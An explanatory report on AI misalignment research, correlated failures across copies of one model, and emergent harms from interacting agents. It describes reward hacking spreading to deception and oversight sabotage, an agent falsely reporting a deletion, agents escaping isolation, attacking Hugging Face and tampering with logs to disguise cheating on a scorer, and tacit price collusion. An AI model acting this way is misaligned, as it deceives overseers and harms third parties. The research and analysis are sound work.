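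The follow-up *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that three measures worked in Anthropic's experiments: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheats, but the misconduct doesn't spread. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that strict instructions not to cheat had the opposite effect. A manager who had not read the research would almost certainly have chosen the strict instructions. The result fits the control experiment with the security class, because in both cases permission changes what the same act implies about whoever performs it.

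Researchers have found it harder to reproduce the spread from cheating to other misconduct than the cheating itself. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the amount of misalignment varied widely, even between two runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. In one such pair, a 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials after the first run and 39 per cent after the second. Comparison models that could not cheat also became slightly more misaligned, so part of the increase is hard to attribute to cheating. Wang and colleagues had found no broad misalignment after reward hacking on real coding tasks, but did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

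*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), a second replication, gave a clearer result. It used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a model could pass only by cheating. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time and became more misaligned. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that never cheated, whereas Golechha and colleagues had seen no measurable benefit from it. The evidence so far suggests that the risk is real, but its size depends heavily on the model and the details of its training.

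### Internal features and changes to training

Wang and colleagues later examined the affected models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They looked for features that became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on wrong answers. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model's answers malicious, and suppressing it in the misaligned versions reduced their misalignment.

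On this account, a model picks up many kinds of character from the text it first learns from, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features weaken, and that restoring some of them brings back good behaviour.

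These experiments change the features directly and observe the result, so they are good evidence that the features contribute to the behaviour, but they don't settle why training on a narrow task strengthens those features. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe two rival explanations, one based on the intentions that the training data implies and the other on the training process itself. Each rests on different models, data and tests, so nobody has been able to compare them fairly. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets using the same procedure and scored eight types of misbehaviour separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways.

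Several remedies appear to take little effort. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on only 200 harmless examples and fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. Models usually mastered the narrow task before becoming misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept more than 90 per cent of task performance.

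Both findings call for caution. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a misaligned model recover within 40 examples of good financial advice, but noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They worked with a single model, so the finding may not apply to Wang and colleagues' experiment, but it shows how easily a superficial difference in the data can be mistaken for a cure. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggests that smaller models are less susceptible, whereas Tice and colleagues produced the effect with three datasets in all their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Extra documents about well-behaved AI, which had improved those models' earlier behaviour, did not protect them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can also hide the problem, leaving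 a model that misbehaves only in the presence of certain cues.

Some attempts to protect models in advance had unintended consequences. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour instead of replacing it. When they used documents to create a new association between cheating and particular ethical positions, the model generalised as they intended.

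Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught an open OpenAI model a written set of rules that included avoiding harm, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. The rules slowed the shift to harmful answers but did not prevent it. After 60 training steps, the model gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of these requests, compared with 82 per cent for the same model without the rules. After 120 steps, the two were about equal. In 92 per cent of cases, the model gave the harmful answer after reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was only a small weapon, compared with 34 per cent for the model without the rules. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such conflicts in training could be one factor in incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents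 had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

### Forecasting misalignment from the data

Finding the cause of an accident is easier than predicting one. The toxic persona feature sometimes revealed misalignment before ordinary tests did, but only after training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came closer to prediction in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

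Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test so far in *Alignment Forecasting*. They combined 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery or deception, into more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a given failure. To imitate a developer working with a new model, they tested forecasters on the five most capable models and on datasets the forecasters had not learned from.

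One way to score a forecaster is to measure how often it gives a higher probability to a case in which the failure increased than to one in which it did not. Random guessing succeeds half the time. Leading AI models that only read a sample of the data succeeded between 48 and 65 per cent of the time. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance, whereas Betley's model could describe its new habits after acquiring them.

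Chen and colleagues' own method succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. In it, an AI agent reads the training data and rates how consistently it encourages the failure in question, and how strongly it encourages misbehaviour of any kind. A simple formula combines these ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the untrained model already shows it. The second rating contributed most to the predictions. The researchers included it because earlier studies had traced emergent misalignment to a broad persona, so in this case the explanation has already improved prediction.

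The forecasts are still too weak to rely on alone. On a test with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, the method was right 69.7 per cent of the time. It predicts answers to multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used it to remove suspicious training examples, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. They tested it only on fine-tuning with 1,000 examples, so they don't know whether it would work for the reinforcement learning that produced Anthropic's result.

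Every question in the benchmark also specifies the failure to look for. Someone preparing the insecure-code dataset in 2024 could have asked such a forecaster about deception, but would have had little reason to ask about praise for Hitler. Chen and colleagues propose hiding some kinds of failure while building a forecaster, then checking whether it still flags the data that causes those failures.

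## How copying makes one flaw fail in many places at once

A flaw that training leaves in a model is present in every copy of its weights. Instances of the model differ only in their instructions, tools and inputs, and in the random choices that language models usually make as they write. Clerks who learned their work from one manual would also differ in memory, habits and attention, so many of their mistakes would differ too. If the same kind of difficult input reaches many instances of a model on the same day, many may get it wrong in the same way. Engineers call these correlated failures, meaning failures that tend to happen together because they share a cause.

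A company that replaces a model's weights can also change every copy it runs at once, whether the new version fixes a flaw or adds one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields now rely on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can reach every product that depends on it.

### The arithmetic of correlated failures

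Suppose *N* instances each do one task a day, and each has a chance *p* of failing. The expected number of failures is *Np*, however strongly the failures are connected. The connection affects how far the number strays from *Np* on a particular day. Let *r* be the correlation between any two instances, which is 0 if one instance's failure gives no information about the other's and 1 if they always fail together. The variance in the number of failures is then

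*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

The part before the square brackets is the variance when failures are independent, with each instance contributing *p*(1 − *p*). Correlation adds 2*rp*(1 − *p*) for each pair of instances. Ten thousand instances form almost 50 million pairs, so even a weak correlation has a large effect. The table shows the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, for *N* = 10,000 and *p* = 0.001.

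| Correlation *r* | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 |

When *r* is 0, between 7 and 13 instances fail on most days. When *r* is 1, there is a 0.1 per cent chance each day that all 10,000 instances fail, and otherwise none do.

Adding more instances makes the number of failures vary less, relative to its expected value, when failures are independent but not when they are correlated. With a million instances and no correlation, the expected number of failures is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 3 per cent of that. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is more than three times the expected number, as it was with 10,000 instances.

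The formula also doesn't determine how many instances fail on a bad day. Two fleets of 10,000 instances could both have *p* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.01 but fail in different patterns. In the first, about 110 instances fail on one day in eleven, and none fail on the other days. In the second, about ten fail independently on an ordinary day, but all 10,000 fail on one day in 100,000. Someone who watched the second fleet for a year would probably conclude that its failures were independent.

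### One update, millions of crashes

An accident in ordinary software resembled the case in the last row of the table. CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs on its customers' computers and regularly receives new rules for detecting attacks. On 19 July 2024, one set of new rules crashed Windows computers running the program.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a new type of rule that expected 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. Several layers of testing and several successful releases had not revealed the mismatch, because all the earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The July rules were the first to require a particular value, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and the computer crashed.

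CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rules after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then they had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that this was under 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but they included machines that hospitals and airlines depended on. Withdrawing the rules did not fix computers already stuck in a loop of crashes. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of the usual number of installations were online again.

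CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages, starting with a small group of computers, so a flaw can appear there while the rest still run the old version. Staging would probably have limited the damage in July 2024, because the flaw crashed computers soon after they received the rules. It protects much less against a flaw that stays hidden until a rare event affects every copy.

### Driverless cars that stopped together

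On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city (Fortune, 2025). Many driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped in the road, some in the middle of intersections.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of them waited in traffic for an answer. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

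Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every 100 minutes, and each request takes one minute of a helper's time. About ten requests arrive each minute, so 15 helpers can keep up easily. If a power cut makes every car request help within the same ten minutes, the helpers can answer only 150 requests in that time, leaving a backlog of 850. Clearing it takes almost another hour, even if no car makes a second request. Asking for help makes each car safer when the others don't need help, but a staffing plan that treats requests as independent will fail when one event triggers many of them at once.

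City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that a supervisor played a video at a public hearing that showed fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Freeing them might require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company manages each car separately. Smith considers the road conditions unusual but foreseeable. Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants.

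In 2026 Waymo's cars also repeated a driving error. On 11 April a car had trouble with a freeway closure, and on 19 April five similar incidents occurred in Phoenix. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Jacobs reports in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that, according to Waymo, the software could fail to recognise a construction zone or could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

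Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis after 13 of them entered freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the US road safety regulator believed all 3,871 had the defect. The other cars had presumably not met the conditions that set it off.

The problem returned in November, when three Waymo cars entered the same closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo had already taken corrective action over the incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

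### Whether different models make different mistakes

Economic theory suggests that a company may have little reason to choose a different model from its competitors, even if it worries about shared flaws. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, and chance decides which firm goes first. Each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one available to both. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm has to take the next name on the list. With its own ranking, it might have spotted a good candidate whom the shared list had placed too low.

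Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a shared algorithm can have a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it. Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm's ranking or the less accurate one it used before. The firm would still prefer its rival to return to a less accurate ranking, because the rival would then take the best candidate less often. The rival would prefer the same of the firm, so both lose from sharing the algorithm, although neither can gain by giving it up alone. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm has a reason to use it, but both are still worse off than if neither did.

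This loss occurs even without a power cut or a faulty update. It disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much welfare a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that the risk does not seem grave.

Firms that choose different models may still get the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032. Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In the first set, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time; if they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 per cent of the time. In the second set, where most questions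 had more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although neither company had publicly described a link between the two models.

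Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but models can also be compared with human forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

How closely models' errors match varies with the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models strayed from what was wanted on 62 tasks, and found almost no correlation between Claude and Gemini (0.12), whereas a group of other leading models had an average correlation of 0.90. In the forecasting study, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. A company that wants two models to check each other therefore has to compare their errors on its own kind of work, rather than just choose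 different suppliers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied AI agents in financial markets, found more correlation between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weaker models from the same company.

Correlations between pairs can also hide the chance that every model fails, as they did in the second imaginary fleet. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. Seventeen problems are a small sample, but even the low end of Chen's margin of error, 3.0 per cent, is above the prediction. Any system that picks one of the models' answers, by majority vote or any other method, will get those 17 problems wrong.

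Models also give similar answers when there is no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested models on 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots. They studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

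Much of the apparent sameness in these numbers came from the models answering the same question. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took answers from Jiang's models and paired those that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 only two to three times as often.

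When asked for a metaphor involving time, the models in Jiang's data still mentioned a river in 90 per cent of their answers. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how varied human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the request made the answers more varied on their main measures, though it did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. A stale metaphor is rarely a failure, so the studies of wrong answers are better evidence about correlated failures.

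### When uniformity helps and when it hurts

Uniformity also has the large advantage of letting a company fix a flaw everywhere after finding it once. A human driver who learns from a near miss does not improve anyone else's driving, but a correction to Waymo's software can reach the whole fleet. Waymo says its cars do better than comparable human drivers and drastically reduce crashes that cause injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall. The cars in a fleet can occasionally fail together and still do far less harm than the drivers they replace, because the expected number of failures depends on *p*, not *r*.

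This advantage depends on the correction working. In late 2025 Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with their red lights flashing. A year later the regulator was investigating whether the update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

Raghavan, who helped develop the theory of monoculture, has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. A common objection is that if every employer used the same algorithm, it could shut the same people out of every job. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants randomly and independently, about 0.3 per cent would get no interview, but when each firm picked one of 20 language models to rank them, about 20 per cent got none.

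In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that jobs matter more than interviews. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the outcomes follow directly from one ranking. They find a different objection stronger, that several algorithms together contain more information than one and that unfamiliar candidates are more likely to get a chance when several are used. Combining the algorithms into one could preserve this benefit, but it is unclear whether that is practical.

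Their reply about jobs doesn't carry over to accidents, because the number of cars that will stall in a power cut isn't fixed. For accidents, the effect of correlation depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If every failure does the same amount of harm, correlation doesn't change the average harm. But a thousand stalled cars can do more than a hundred times as much harm as ten, because they block fire engines and one another. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, then for the 10,000 instances in the table, average harm is about ten times as great with a correlation of 0.01 as with none.

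Correlation can also reduce harm. Suppose all 10,000 instances have access to the same secret and a failure means revealing it, so a single failure does all the damage. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is above 99.99 per cent, but if the instances always fail together, it is 0.1 per cent.

Uniformity is a disadvantage when one instance has to catch another's mistakes. If a worker and a checker each miss a kind of error one time in 100, independently, both will miss it one time in 10,000, but if they share the same blind spot, both will miss it one time in 100 and the checker adds nothing. Kim and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they used language models to grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. The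 effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company.

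## How interacting agents produce outcomes nobody designed

Copies of one model share its flaws, so they can fail together without communicating. Agents that communicate or use the same equipment can also produce results that none would have produced alone. This can happen even when every agent does its own task correctly, so testing agents one at a time misses some of what they can do as a group.

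The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. Most of those pairs may never interact. If every agent reports only to a central coordinator, 1,000 agents need just 1,000 connections. A shared folder also needs only one connection per agent, but it lets any agent leave files for any other. An engineer who sees 1,000 connections on the network diagram could easily overlook the nearly half a million pairs of agents that can interact through the folder.

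How far a bad practice spreads depends on *R*, the average number of other agents to which each affected agent passes it on. If one agent starts it, the expected number of agents that adopt it is 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *R*) when *R* is below 1. That total is 2 agents when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *R* is above 1, the sum has no limit and the practice may spread until every agent has it, though it can still die out early by chance. A small change in how often agents read one another's messages can therefore greatly change how many agents adopt the practice, and a trial with half a dozen agents would hardly reveal this.

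### Normal accidents and the reply to them

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of accidents that arise from interactions. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Pumps that supplied cooling water stopped, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure but then failed to close. A light in the control room suggested the valve had shut, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor held too much water when it was losing water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

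Perrow argued that such accidents are likely in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. In complex interaction, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In tight coupling, a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since most problems there can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow called its accidents "normal" because he thought they followed from the design, even if they were rare.

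Adding safety equipment does not necessarily help, because it adds more parts that can interact. An organisation running a complex system also needs people on the spot who are free to investigate, but if the system is tightly coupled there is no time to investigate, so staff need to follow a rehearsed response under central control. Perrow thought no organisation could fully meet both needs, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power.

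A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. The staff trained constantly, treated small errors as warnings, and let whoever knew most take charge when events sped up. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger on the flight deck can stop a landing. An organisation can therefore run on strict central rules most of the time and still let people on the spot take over, which weakens Perrow's claim that the two are incompatible.

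A good safety record can also owe a lot to luck. Scott Sagan examined the American military's handling of nuclear weapons, which had never led to an accidental nuclear explosion, and found a long series of near misses. In 1968 a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed a few miles from an early-warning radar base in Greenland. The plane was there as a safety measure, so that its crew could check whether the base had been attacked if communications with it failed. If the plane had hit the base, the crash could have looked like an attack. Sagan concluded in 1993 that Perrow's theory was the better guide.

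Other critics doubted that the theory fitted even its main example, Three Mile Island. Perrow gave no method for measuring complexity or coupling, so it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out that a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and that operators there had also cut back the cooling. An engineer at the company that made both reactors warned colleagues in writing, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. On this view, the accident was caused by an ordinary failure to pass on information, which better management could have prevented.

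If Perrow is right, companies should avoid some combinations of AI agents or keep them loosely coupled, whereas the Berkeley group's view implies that companies can run such systems safely with enough practice and attention. But aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers had decades to learn how their equipment behaved, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

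In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six AI agents and invited twenty AI researchers to test them over two weeks, with both ordinary requests and deliberate attempts to cause trouble. Each agent had its own virtual computer, storage that lasted between conversations, and an email account. It could run commands and rewrite its own instruction files. Four of the agents used Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They talked to their owners, to other people and in some cases to each other on the chat service Discord.

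The team reported eleven cases in detail and counted at least ten significant security breaches. Many required only one agent and a persuasive stranger. One agent refused to reveal its owner's social security number, then passed on the full text of an email that contained it. Another agreed to keep a stranger's secret and, after some prodding, deleted its own email setup to get rid of the message. It reported success, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

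Other cases required two agents. A researcher told the agents Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Nobody gave them a reason to stop, and the exchange went on for at least nine days. It used only about 60,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or about half a novel. The two agents also designed a procedure for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for, and Flux scheduled a task that would check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

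In another trial, Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. Ash correctly diagnosed the mistake but did not intervene, and Flux took about six minutes to resolve the confusion. People misread the interactions too. The researchers got the idea of testing for endless conversations from an owner who thought two agents were stuck in one, panicked and shut Flux down. In fact, a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. Perrow had this kind of interaction in mind, where the person in charge can see each part acting but misunderstands what connects them.

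Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures could happen and did not try to estimate how often they do. The participants were looking for weaknesses. The software was at an early stage, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The agents rarely took the initiative even when their owners told them to act autonomously, so the study probably understates what more independent agents would do. The agents also resisted some attacks. They recognised one attempt at manipulation and, in another case, coordinated with each other over a suspicious request for their configuration files.

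### Prices that stayed high without an agreement

Most of the failures in that laboratory involved a mistake by some agent, often encouraged by a person. But agents can also do exactly what their owners ask and still produce a result that harms everyone else. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products and each lets an agent based on GPT-4 set its prices. In each of 300 rounds, each agent set a price, then learned both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents could write plans for their own use in the next round, but could communicate with each other only through prices.

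Each agent's instructions were to maximise its firm's long-run profit. They did not suggest cooperating with the other firm or avoiding price wars, and did not mention that the competitor was a computer. Even so, the agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, the price at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone.

We can use the experiment's demand formula to show why high prices can last. If each unit costs 1 to make, the profits per round are roughly as follows.

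| Situation | Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive prices | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Prices a monopolist would set | 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

When both prices are high, firm A can gain about 7 in one round by undercutting firm B. If B responds by dropping to the competitive price and A follows, A earns about 12 less in each round of this price war than if it had kept its price high. A firm that expects the war to last even one round therefore does better not to undercut, and neither firm has to propose anything to the other.

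The agents' behaviour fits this reasoning. On average, each agent lowered or raised its price after the other did, and this effect faded over several rounds. To test whether the written plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned a simulation to an earlier round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the plans alone, since a model's written reasoning may not determine its actions.

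Small differences in the wording of the instructions also mattered. One version repeated that the agent should protect profitability, and another included the point that a lower price usually brings more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's. Few managers would guess that the first version would make their customers pay more. The main result also held when different algorithms competed, and in later tests with the much more capable GPT-5.2.

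Firms would welcome this consequence, which would come at their customers' expense. It also poses a problem for competition law, which usually depends on showing an agreement between firms. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

A simulated market with two sellers is much simpler than most real markets, where new competitors can enter and customers can bargain. The paper cites evidence that firms using AI for pricing have increased their markups faster than others, but firms could also raise markups by learning more about what their customers will pay. The experiment shows that agents can keep prices high without anyone intending it, but not how much this happens in real markets.

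### The Hugging Face accident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during tests designed to involve no interaction between agents. The main test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and each agent was supposed to be isolated in its own environment.

The agents had begun communicating two months earlier. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a message in a shared internal service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found messages like this and began writing their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access.

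On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the agents' improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and took it down. The next day, investigators found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline and built a replacement with tighter restrictions over 5 and 6 July. Incident-response leaders still did not know about the message board or realise how important the agents' communication was. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

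On 8 July the agents again got past their isolation and reached the internet, and one of them started a new message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that more than 50 agents had posted on it within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The test was designed so that no two agents would interact, but with 1,200 agents on the board, 719,400 different pairs could. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

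Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found suspicious activity in their own systems, and on 20 July they found evidence that their agents were behind the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

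In September the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses from 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that other researchers agreed, but found no sign that the agents broke in during this early attempt. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the activity went further than OpenAI had described. People outside the company also linked its agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case said that OpenAI's staff learned their AI was responsible only after an outside group had found it.

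Part of this sequence closely matches Perrow's theory. A service that OpenAI provided for one purpose became a hidden connection between agents that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Impossible tasks and persistent agents were not new, but their combination with a message board gave stuck agents a way to recruit others.

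Before 8 July, however, the system was not tightly coupled. More than five weeks passed between the internal team's observations in late May and the restart of the tests on 7 July. In that time, OpenAI had at least three opportunities to halt the tests until it understood what the agents were doing. As in the years before Three Mile Island, some people had the warning, but those in charge did not act. Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, and this case hardly fits that description. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

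The repair in early July only closed the route the agents had used. The restarted tests still gave similar agents the same kind of difficult tasks, and they found another route within about a day. After that, a slow response would have come too late. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of the work of the breach within 13 hours.

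### What people had expected

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and found a message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later said she had at first wrongly supposed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. When she read that agents had been leaving each other notes, she thought this might be a garbled reference to something routine, such as the summaries a long-running agent writes for itself.

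The agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, although some were still looking for solutions to particular tasks. Cotra had also thought that they attacked to steal the test's answers, but by then they no longer needed them. Greenblatt explains that within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce a correct answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. But after reading a paper about the test, they wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer and fail those that had cheated.

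Much of the break-in was therefore an attempt to get around an obstacle that did not exist. An agent working alone would probably have wasted only its own time by making this mistake. On the message board, agents divided up work based on it. Agents counted as "poisoned" once they had seen a cheated answer, some agents assigned work to others, and several groups tried different ways to make the cheating look legitimate, including attempts to tamper with records of their actions.

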